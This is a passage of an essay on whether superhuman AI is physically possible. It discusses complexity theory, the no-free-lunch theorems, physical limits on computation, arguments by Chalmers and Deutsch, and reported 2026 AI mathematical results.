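Often nobody knows whether a problem requires an enormous search. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. It is in the class NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check.

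Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast solution. Nobody has proved it in the 55 years since the question arose. Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that theorems have ruled out whole families of possible proofs.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers like the determinant, but with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant efficiently, but the size of any such circuit for the permanent must grow faster than every fixed power of n. P ≠ NP itself is well supported but still unproven, though two days after the proofs appeared,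 Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off.

If P ≠ NP, no ordinary computer program can quickly solve every case of an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest problems in NP. Extending this to quantum computers requires a further conjecture. Grabowska and Gunia correctly call it a conjecture in one part of their paper but write elsewhere that quantum algorithms "certainly" cannot solve these problems.

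Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave a lot open, because it would concern exact solutions in the worst cases. The cases that people care about may be much easier, and an approximate solution may be enough. For example, a delivery company might want the shortest route through a set of towns, which is an NP-complete type of problem. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, recall that two researchers independently found a fast algorithm in 1976 whose route is never more than 1.5 times the shortest, provided that a detour is never shorter than going direct. If human reasoning is computable, P ≠ NP would also limit people as it limits machines, so it gives no reason to think that machines cannot far surpass us.

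P ≠ NP would not guarantee that our codes are safe from a superintelligence. Most encryption relies on a few particular mathematical problems, which might have shortcuts even if NP-complete problems do not. But Shannon proved that one old method, the one-time pad, is unbreakable. It combines a message with a random key of the same length, which the sender uses only once. Someone who intercepts the result but knows nothing about the key learns only the message's length, because every message of that length corresponds to some equally likely key. So no mind could read every encrypted message without information about the key.

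A proof that P = NP might also change less than people expect. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would count as fast under the definition of P, but it would need 10^100 steps when n is 10.

Researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that better methods can reduce the base of this exponential but cannot avoid exponential growth. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another refutation, which a research version of Claude had discovered, with a proof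 in Lean. The notation 2^o(n) means the exponent grows more slowly than n.

Every argument that a task is intractable because the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true can no longer rely on that premise. But the new algorithms have not made hard problems easy. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best theoretical bound begins to differ from trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

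### The no-free-lunch theorem

Pinker's view that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments has a mathematical counterpart. In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved several "no free lunch" theorems about search and optimisation. Suppose an algorithm is looking for a high value of an unknown function f by testing one point after another, never the same point twice. For any two such algorithms A and B, and any number m of tests:

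Σ P(results | f, m, A) = Σ P(results | f, m, B)

Even the best search algorithm does no better than picking points at random when its performance is averaged over every possible function between two given finite sets, with each function equally likely.

Mathematics rules out predicting every sequence better than chance. Suppose the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s are both 1. The full sequence is 110 or 111, and if these are equally likely, no method of predicting the last digit is right more than half the time. The same is true after a million 1s in a row if every continuation is still equally likely.

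Grabowska and Gunia regard the theorems as an obstacle to general intelligence and say that researchers still dispute how serious it is. Aaronson replies that the world is not uniformly random. If it were, learning would be useless to everyone, including people.

Orderly worlds are rare among the possible ones. There are 2^n sequences of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) computer programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be generated by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. Almost all sequences have no pattern worth learning, and averaging over them equally hides any advantage a learner has on the few that do. Our world has stable laws, and a system that exploits them can do well at many tasks. AIXI's weights reflect a similar assumption, since they favour environments that short programs can generate.

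The theorem rules out an algorithm that beats all others in every logically possible environment, but a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would not need one.

### Limits that experts believed in

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was not the only believed limit to fall in 2026. Multiplication had already supplied an earlier example. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts that people believed for millennia that the method taught in schools was the fastest. It takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 1960 a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster one. To multiply 10a + b by 10c + d, the school method calculates four products: ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba noticed that three are enough, because

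ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

Applying the same trick repeatedly to the parts of long numbers reduces the cost to about n^1.585 steps.

Later methods reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit integers, and the mathematicians David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven got it down to about n log n. Most experts thought this was the limit. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results, including a multiplication algorithm that needs only about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^−182. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) remarks that, unlike this one, most of the other surprising results "were at least supposed to be true".

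For numbers a trillion bits long, the new formula saves about one step in 10^54, even if we ignore constant factors. But theorists care about what happens as n grows without limit, and by that measure Harvey considers the improvement enormous. The gains of the preceding decades had all been smaller than a factor of log log n, which (log n)^ε eventually exceeds.

Experts can also be too optimistic. The school method of multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and by August 2026 others had reduced it to about 2.37. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. In October, OpenAI published an algorithm with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is possible. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about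 5.6 million steps rather than the roughly one million many had hoped for.

The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, shows how much a limit can depend on the assumptions behind its proof. Engineers have calculated it since 1965 with the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI's October release included a slightly faster method, though Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, did not expect anyone to use it in practice soon. On 24 November OpenAI settled the question almost completely for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, sets out the two bounds. For any ε > 0, however small:

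at least c × N(log N)^(1/2) operations are necessary

about N(log N)^(1/2 + ε) operations are enough

Here c is a positive constant. The proofs of both bounds have been checked in Lean. Unlike the old belief about multiplication, the lower bound is a theorem, so no superintelligence will find a linear circuit that beats it.

Jacques Morgenstern had proved in 1973 that about N log N operations are necessary, but only for circuits whose weights never exceed one in absolute value. His theorem still holds, and the new circuits need fewer operations because their weights can be arbitrarily large. Maier points out that such weights may cause numerical problems on a real computer. The linear-circuit model also ignores the time spent moving data, which accounts for most of the time real Fourier transforms take. Ignoring constant factors, Maier estimates that the best possible program would process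 a million samples only four or five times faster, because the logarithm is then roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5.

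## What is the case that greater-than-human intelligence is physically possible?

The usual case starts from human brains. They show that matter can think, nothing we know suggests that they think as well as matter can, and machines escape some of the constraints under which brains evolved. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), from a research project on the future of AI, sets out the argument roughly like this:

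1. Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Brains do not appear to be near the limit of possible intelligence.
3. Machines have some built-in advantages over brains.
4. Therefore, AI that outperforms people is very likely to be physically possible.

This claim applies the comparative principle to intelligence. AI Impacts calls a set of AI systems "superhuman" if together they match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is more demanding because it requires greatly outperforming people at almost everything.

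In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar claim in The Independent, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that "there is no physical law precluding particles from being organised" to perform more advanced computations than the particles in human brains do. Coming from these scientists, the statement is good evidence that no known law rules this out. But they did not argue for it, and they introduced it by saying that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", which is false if taken literally. Their statement is also about computation, and it takes a further step to conclude that machines could out-invent human researchers and outsmart financial markets, as they went on to imagine.

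### One brain or eight billion

AI Impacts defines human-level intelligence as performing each task as well as the people who are good at it. No single person can do this, so AI Impacts denies that one brain proves such intelligence possible. A machine with this full range might need far more resources than a brain. For example, if a brain had room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could follow any career would need much more storage.

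The human population as a whole has the full range of human abilities. AI Impacts treats it as one system and counts only the labour of the person who does a task as the cost of that task, much as a surgeon's fee does not include the upkeep of the rest of humanity. On this accounting, humanity is already a physical system that can do anything as well as the most proficient human, at the cost of human labour.

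The accounting seems fair, but it matters which resources the description of the capability includes. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so the world's eight billion brains use about 160 gigawatts. A far smaller group would include an expert at every task, but no single person is an expert at all of them. We therefore have a precedent for the full range of human abilities on the power supply of a population, but not on 20 watts. The worry about storage has weakened since 2022, because a single language model now contains more knowledge of law, medicine and number theory than any one person has.

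The claim that brains are not near the limit also needs some qualification, because it depends on the task. AI Impacts points out that people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and that no intelligence could choose lunch from a menu much better than we do. In Go, by contrast, programs now easily beat the best players. Even where nobody can improve on the result, a machine may reach it faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts thinks there is room for much better performance on a wide range of tasks, but says it has not seen a careful accounting of them.

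### Emulation, evolution and extension

Chalmers gave more formal arguments in 2010. He used "AI" for artificial systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for those more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for those as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that all three would exist, probably within centuries, unless a "defeater" such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevented it. This is a stronger claim than that such systems are physically possible.

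His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ in the body appears to be one, which is a reason to think the brain is too. The premise about our ability to emulate the brain assumes that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like and that biology will keep progressing. The last premise is true by definition if we measure intelligence by behaviour.

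The emulation argument supports only the possibility of human-level AI. Chalmers points out that, beyond a certain point, making a brain emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Aaronson's example of a sped-up Einstein reaches superintelligence because he counts a great increase in speed as superintelligence, whereas Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate.

The evolutionary argument has two premises:

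1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, we can produce AI.

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should be able to produce the same level of intelligence much faster. However, evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Its success on Earth does not rule this out, because anyone who asks how likely it was must live on a planet where it succeeded, even if it fails nearly everywhere else. A need for luck would make intelligence more difficult to produce, but it would still be physically possible, since it has already happened.

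To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers uses the extension argument:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, we will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

A method is extendible if people can easily improve it and improving it yields more intelligent systems. The second and third premises follow from this definition, so only the first is open to dispute. Biological reproduction does not appear to be extendible, since getting better at reproducing would not give us cleverer children. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. The progress of language models from GPT-3 to GPT-6 suggests that he was right.

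However, the extension argument assumes that greater-than-human intelligence is physically possible, so it cannot show that it is. If human intelligence were the highest that physics allows, no method that reached it would be extendible, however easily engineers could change its details. Chalmers acknowledges that an opponent could say we are already at the limit, but he finds this implausible, mainly because of what we know about brains and physics.

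### How far brains are from the limits of physics

AI Impacts quotes comparisons between brains and machines that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The first two rows of the table give these figures, and the third compares power supplies.

| | Human brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of basic steps | A neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second | A chip's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second | About 10 million |
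| Signal speed | Some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, for light | About a million |
| Power | About 20 watts | 100 million watts or more, for a large data centre | At least 5 million |

These ratios don't mean that a machine would think ten million times faster, because a chip does little in one tick of its clock, while the brain's 86 billion or so neurons all work at once. The figure for signals is easier to interpret. At 100 metres a second, a signal crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in 1.5 milliseconds, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine's size isn't limited by the birth canal, as a brain's is, so a machine could be as large as a small country and still send signals between its parts about as quickly as a brain does.

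Physics also limits how much computation a given supply of energy can support. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The brain's 20 watts would therefore allow

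20 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures a second

Nobody knows how many erasures the brain's activity amounts to, but we can make a rough comparison. A brain has perhaps 10^15 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, and each might carry about one signal a second on average. Landauer's limit would then allow seven million erasures per signal. Unless a signal amounts to millions of erasures, the brain uses much more energy than physics requires.

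That does not mean we know how to do better. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts to perform about 10^15 simple arithmetic operations a second. If we crudely assume that one such operation is equivalent to one synaptic signal, the brain does the same work with a thirty-fifth of the power. Machines currently compensate by using much more electricity. In principle, they could use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information, and computers can be designed to erase very little.

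The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher ceiling in 2000. A theorem of quantum mechanics implies that a system with energy E above its lowest state can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, E would be mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules. The limit is then

2E/(πħ) ≈ 5 × 10^50 operations a second

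A computer working at this rate would resemble a nuclear explosion, so nobody expects to build one. But Lloyd's limit still rules out some scenarios. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined AIs that design faster hardware for themselves, doubling their speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that after four years they would be infinitely fast. Chalmers notes that the known laws of physics forbid this. A one-kilogram computer that started at 10^15 operations a second could double its speed at most 118 times before reaching the limit.

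### More computation does not guarantee more intelligence

A system's intelligence depends on how it uses its computation as well as how much it has. A pocket calculator running at Lloyd's limit would still only do arithmetic. A larger brain does not always think better either. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement.

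IBM's Deep Blue examined some 200 million chess positions a second when it defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program on an ordinary phone now plays much better while examining far fewer positions, because it evaluates them more accurately. Without better evaluation, extra speed may achieve as little as it does in a blind search.

Landauer's and Lloyd's figures therefore remove one possible obstacle, a shortage of computation. To show that greater intelligence is possible, we also need to know that some physically possible program turns the extra computation into better results. Neither the figures nor the 2014 statement covers this.

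People solve harder problems when they have more time, better notes or good colleagues, so the limits on what one person can do in an afternoon are partly limits on resources. Developers have also found that language models of broadly the same design generally become more capable when trained with more computation. This evidence makes it likely that more computation can produce greater intelligence than ours, but we can't infer from it how much greater.

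### Are people already at a limit?

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the highest intelligence that physics allows. The history of the brain supports him. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. The difficulty of feeding a large brain and giving birth to it is a more ordinary explanation for why this growth stopped than a physical limit on thinking, and neither problem applies to machines.

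A subtler objection is that we might be at a local maximum. Every possible mind can be pictured as a point on a landscape whose height represents intelligence. If human minds are on top of a low hill, every small step leads down, even if there are mountains in the distance, so gradual changes to something like us would never produce anything more intelligent.

Chalmers replies that minds can vary in a huge number of ways, so it is unlikely that every small change would lower intelligence. Designers can also use what he calls "hill-leaping", where they notice a promising region of possible designs some distance away and start again there. Engineers already do this when they build language models without copying the brain's anatomy. He allows that some regions might be out of reach through either small changes or leaps.

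The objection that human intelligence is at a local maximum matters less to the question of physical possibility than it seems to. A local maximum would make greater intelligence hard to produce, but only a global maximum would make it impossible. Someone who accepts that the maximum is merely local has already accepted that greater intelligence could exist.

### Diminishing returns

The case for AI++ depends on machines repeatedly designing better machines, and diminishing returns could stop that process. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. That machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers points out that the argument requires a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence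 always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to such an explosion. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than we are, the next is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5 per cent more than that, and so on. However long this continues, intelligence approaches a ceiling:

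1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The machines would never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than us. But returns can diminish without creating a ceiling. If the gains were 10 per cent, then a half of that, then a third of it, then a quarter, and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any given level, though it would take about 620 generations just to double. So anyone arguing for a ceiling has to show how quickly progress gets harder, not just that it does.

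Chalmers suspects that returns might even increase at first. He thinks the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Turing's mathematical education and his colleagues' work on related problems weaken the example. Chalmers adds that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

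As with the local maximum, much of this concerns what designers could reach and how soon. A process that levels off 21 per cent above human intelligence would still have produced AI+. The levelling off would show only that this way of making machines does not lead any higher, not that nothing higher could exist.

### Intelligence without a single scale

All these arguments use the terms "more" and "less" intelligence, but Pinker denied that a single scale exists. Kevin Kelly, who helped to launch the magazine *Wired*, argued similarly in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. For example, a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly also thought that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind could be best at everything.

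Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection and restated his argument in terms of separate cognitive capacities, such as programming or scientific reasoning. Let G(x) measure how much of some capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G in any system that x is able to create. He calls G self-amplifying, starting from us, if

- we can create something with more of the capacity than we have, so that G′(us) > G(us), and
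- in the systems that follow, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least the same factor.

Suppose we create a system with δ times as much of the capacity as we have, where δ is greater than 1. It can then create one with at least δ times as much again. If every system does what it can, then after n generations

G(system n) ≥ δ^n × G(us)

If each generation has 1.1 times the capacity of the last (δ = 1.1), the capacity grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. The capacity could be programming ability, for example, if programmers create a better programmer, which creates a better one still. The calculation does not require a general scale of intelligence.

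We also care about capacities that do not amplify themselves, such as curing diseases or making peace. Chalmers says that one capacity "loosely tracks" another if we can reach any given level of the second by raising the first far enough. This cannot be true of every capacity, since no increase in programming ability will let a system play noughts and crosses better than perfectly, and physics presumably limits the other capacities as well. Chalmers can allow for these limits because his argument needs the link to hold only over a limited range.

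He considers it an open question how closely different capacities are linked. He finds a link between programming and science more plausible than one between programming and happiness. The link can also be indirect, since a system that is good at design might create other systems with abilities it lacks.

Kelly's main point doesn't defeat the restated argument, because even if most pairs of minds have no overall ranking, one mind can be at least as good as another at everything and much better at many things. People and squirrels have no overall ranking if each is better at something. But a machine that beat every human at science, strategy, persuasion and spatial memory would rank above us under any reasonable way of combining these abilities.

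The point about trade-offs is stronger, because a system with a fixed amount of energy and material often has to give up one ability to improve another. But a machine can use more of both than a brain does, and a larger system can have separate parts for separate tasks, just as a hospital employs both surgeons and pharmacists. Trade-offs may mean that a superintelligence needs a lot of energy and material, but they make it impossible only if it needs more than is physically available.

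### What AI had achieved by late 2026

Machines have now done some intellectual work that nobody had managed, so the case does not rest wholly on arguments about limits. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the day after its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and that two of the checking programs have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false statement.

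It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided Claude to a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician steered the work for months, and thinks that current AI could not have done it alone.

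Even if that is right, Alpöge and Claude together are a physical system, and they did what no unaided person had done. Chalmers's definition of AI+ includes people whose minds technology has extended, if they are intelligent enough, so the machine does not have to work alone. But the example does not show that a machine by itself is a better mathematician than any human.

Other results involved less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the 377 results in OpenAI's release of 6 October came from a single prompt. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture implies, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments.

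杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October, using a new auxiliary equation, and OpenAI had a version in Lean the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. People solved it in three dimensions only in 2025.

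These successes show that physics does not confine mathematical discovery to human brains, but it is more disputed whether they tell us much about other kinds of thinking. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, which was amazing but did not generalise to much else. Computers can check a proof mechanically, and Claude could draw on more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written for Mathlib, but medicine and business have nothing comparable.

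In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says he expects the methods to work for anything one can definitely test, including the design of better AI. He also answers the suspicion that AI succeeds only at famous problems that happen to suit it. He says that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for.

Marcus and Yudkowsky both think that AI advances fastest where it can check its results, but they differ about how much of what we care about can be checked this way. Pinker's point about experiments applies to anything that takes years to test, such as a new drug. Slow tests delay progress, but they do not show that a better-than-human drug designer is impossible.

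A system's failure at a task is weak evidence that its successors will fail, and even weaker evidence that physics forbids success. In the months before the proof, an earlier version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and produced only a weaker result, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. According to Mowshowitz, the forecasting site Metaculus was still predicting in July that the proof would come in the 2040s, and just before it appeared the forecast was about 2035.

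AI's capabilities are nevertheless very uneven. The Riemann proof is correct, but mathematicians cannot yet follow it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that writing it out would take about 60,000 pages. Finding a proof and explaining it are different capabilities, and human mathematicians are usually expected to do both. Language models also still guess when they should admit that they don't know a fact.

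The contrast is greatest in physical work. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. A model could practise each task five times, keeping only its notes and code, before attempting it in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

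This pattern gives Pinker and Kelly some support, because a system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but be unable to do the washing. Current systems substantially surpass people at some tasks but fall short at too many others to be superhuman by AI Impacts' definition.

The gap in physical skills is closing quickly, though. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robotics benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every system designed to control robots. Robots remain slow, and most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. But people load washing machines every day, so we know that the task is physically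 possible.

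## Is everything that physics permits achievable with enough knowledge?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that any transformation of physical things is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". People may still never do some of the things that physics allows, but on this view knowledge could remove any obstacle to doing them. In a passage that appears in the reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he applies this even to transformations with a fixed deadline and fixed resources.

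The law-bound principle is only that whatever no law forbids is physically possible. Deutsch adds that someone with enough knowledge could achieve it. If he is right, showing that physics allows a superintelligence also shows that someone with enough knowledge could build one.

### Tasks and constructors

Deutsch's claim rests on constructor theory, his proposal to base physics on which tasks are possible. A constructor is anything that can perform a task and then perform it again. Catalysts are constructors, such as the iron that helps hydrogen and nitrogen combine into ammonia and is unchanged afterwards. Heat engines, living cells and car factories are also constructors, at least approximately.

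Real constructors make mistakes and wear out, so a task can count as possible even if no device performs it perfectly. But for any error rate above zero, the laws of physics must allow a device that makes errors less often.

Deutsch also uses "knowledge" in an unusual sense, to mean information that tends to keep itself in existence once it is physically embodied in a suitable environment. Genes are knowledge in this sense because they build organisms that copy them. So is the plan of a ship whose owners replace every plank over the centuries, because the plan outlasts the wood. Deutsch thinks most physically possible transformations happen only if someone creates the relevant knowledge and applies it. For example, car parts jostling at random will practically never assemble themselves into a car.

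### The argument that there are only two classes

Deutsch argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose no law of nature forbids a task, but nobody ever performs it beyond a certain accuracy.
2. This may just be an accident. Perhaps nobody tries.
3. Or people may lack the knowledge or wealth they need. Deutsch calls such obstacles "parochial", and they do not make the task impossible.
4. The only other explanation is an obstacle that would defeat people whatever they knew. But a true statement that such an obstacle exists would express a law of nature.
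5. That law would forbid the task, which contradicts the first step. So there is no such obstacle.

The blog post *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the complaint that this is a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. It replies that Deutsch's real claim is that there are no barriers to knowledge. This is substantive because the laws of physics could have allowed tasks that nobody could learn to perform.

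The weakest step is the claim that an obstacle no knowledge could remove must be a law. Philosophers often explain the difference between laws and accidents with two mile-wide spheres, one of solid gold and one of uranium-235. Neither exists. The laws of nature rule out the uranium sphere, which would explode long before anyone finished assembling it, but the absence of the gold one is an accident. Deutsch needs this distinction, and he rejects the view that laws merely summarise what happens. But some obstacles might be as permanent as a law and still be accidents, and a shortage of matter could be one of them.

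### Shortages of matter

Many shortages do give way to knowledge. The gold sphere would weigh about 42 billion tonnes, while people have mined only a little over 200,000 tonnes of gold in all of history. But gold can be made from hydrogen. Deutsch describes a machine that uses a particle accelerator to do this, first fusing some of the hydrogen for power if it is short of energy. To turn a mass m of hydrogen into a mass M of gold, relativity requires an energy E of at least

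E = (M − m)c²

The requirement matters only if the gold has to weigh more than the hydrogen. So anyone with enough hydrogen, energy and knowledge need not run out of gold.

A shortage of matter in general is a harder case. Deutsch conjectures a composition principle, under which any network of possible tasks is itself possible. If it is possible to turn a supply of hydrogen into a gold coin, it should also be possible to turn 10^90 such supplies into 10^90 coins. But the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, and most of its galaxies are already too far away for us ever to reach, so no amount of knowledge would enable us to make that many coins.

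Deutsch does not count building the constructor, or obtaining what is needed to build it, as part of performing a task. He calls the version that includes these preliminaries "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who made the Israelite slaves find their own materials for bricks. Making the coins is a possible task for someone who already has the hydrogen, but the pharaonic version is impossible for us. Deutsch accepts that whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. Anyone who wants to build something new faces the pharaonic version, because they must start from whatever is available.

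He hopes to close this gap by deriving the universe's initial state from deeper principles about which tasks are possible. For example, a principle that long computations must be possible would rule out many initial states. Deutsch and Marletto (2026), in *Constructor theory of time*, go further and say that the initial conditions must be consequences of the laws. A permanent shortage would then follow from the laws too, and Deutsch's argument would survive. But it would class many capabilities as impossible, including some that we would ordinarily call physically possible. Nobody has yet derived the amount of matter within our reach from such principles.

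In the 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a finite supply of matter would limit progress. Deutsch replied that cosmological theories change about once a decade and that he guesses there is no such limit. If there were one, he said, it would come from the initial conditions of our universe, and we would still be free to choose how to use the computation we had. This is a reasonable defence of his optimism, but it allows that there might be a limit no knowledge could remove.

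The supply of matter hardly limits a modest superintelligence, because the Earth could provide billions of times the material and power that a human brain uses. A shortage of matter would only affect capabilities on an astronomical scale.

### Shortages of time

Deutsch and Marletto keep the strict division, writing that there is "no third option between possible and impossible". In constructor theory the basic laws do not mention time, and a task does not specify how long it should take. A constructor only has to signal that it has finished. Without this requirement, a computer that kept switching between "yes" and "no" would count as answering every question, including undecidable ones.

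A task that takes 10^30 years can therefore count as possible, even though the stars will have burnt out long before then. To add a deadline, one can include a timer in the task. The input is then the raw materials and a timer that has just started, and the output is the finished product and a timer that has just run out.

Building a superintelligence is therefore a different task from building one within ten years using the resources we have today. The laws of physics might allow the first and forbid the second, and Deutsch's argument does not help us find out whether they do.

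### Can we know that a task is possible before anyone has a design?

Deutsch points out that physicists can use known laws to show that a task is impossible, but in the usual way of doing physics they cannot show that one is possible until someone has designed a device to perform it. People once argued about whether aeroplanes and nuclear power were possible. In 2012 Deutsch listed controlled fusion, universal quantum computers and molecular assemblers among the continuing disputes, and said that the participants relied more on intuition than on science.

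Deutsch thinks that anyone who calls a task possible without a design for it must be relying, at least implicitly, on a general principle such as the composition principle. If true, such a principle would rule out obstacles even from undiscovered laws. That would justify going from "no known law forbids superintelligence" to "no law forbids it". However, these principles are conjectures, and Deutsch says they may be false.

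He uses this kind of reasoning to argue that there could be a universal constructor, a programmable machine able to perform every possible task. Engineers could program a robot to do anything that people can give instructions for. If that robot could not perform some possible task, other intelligent beings could presumably build one that could. A device that passed each task to the right robot would combine the two into one system, and it seems implausible that a law of nature would prevent this.

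Even if each task can be done by some device, though, there may be no single device that can do them all. Deutsch and Marletto give an example from quantum theory. The spin of a particle can point along any axis, and for each axis some device can reverse it, but no single device can reverse every spin without being told the axis. We cannot sort the spins first, because measuring an unknown spin generally disturbs it. We can usually tell a chess problem from a medical one, so this obstacle does not prevent us from combining Pinker's separate gadgets into one system.

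### Repeating ten minutes of Niagara Falls

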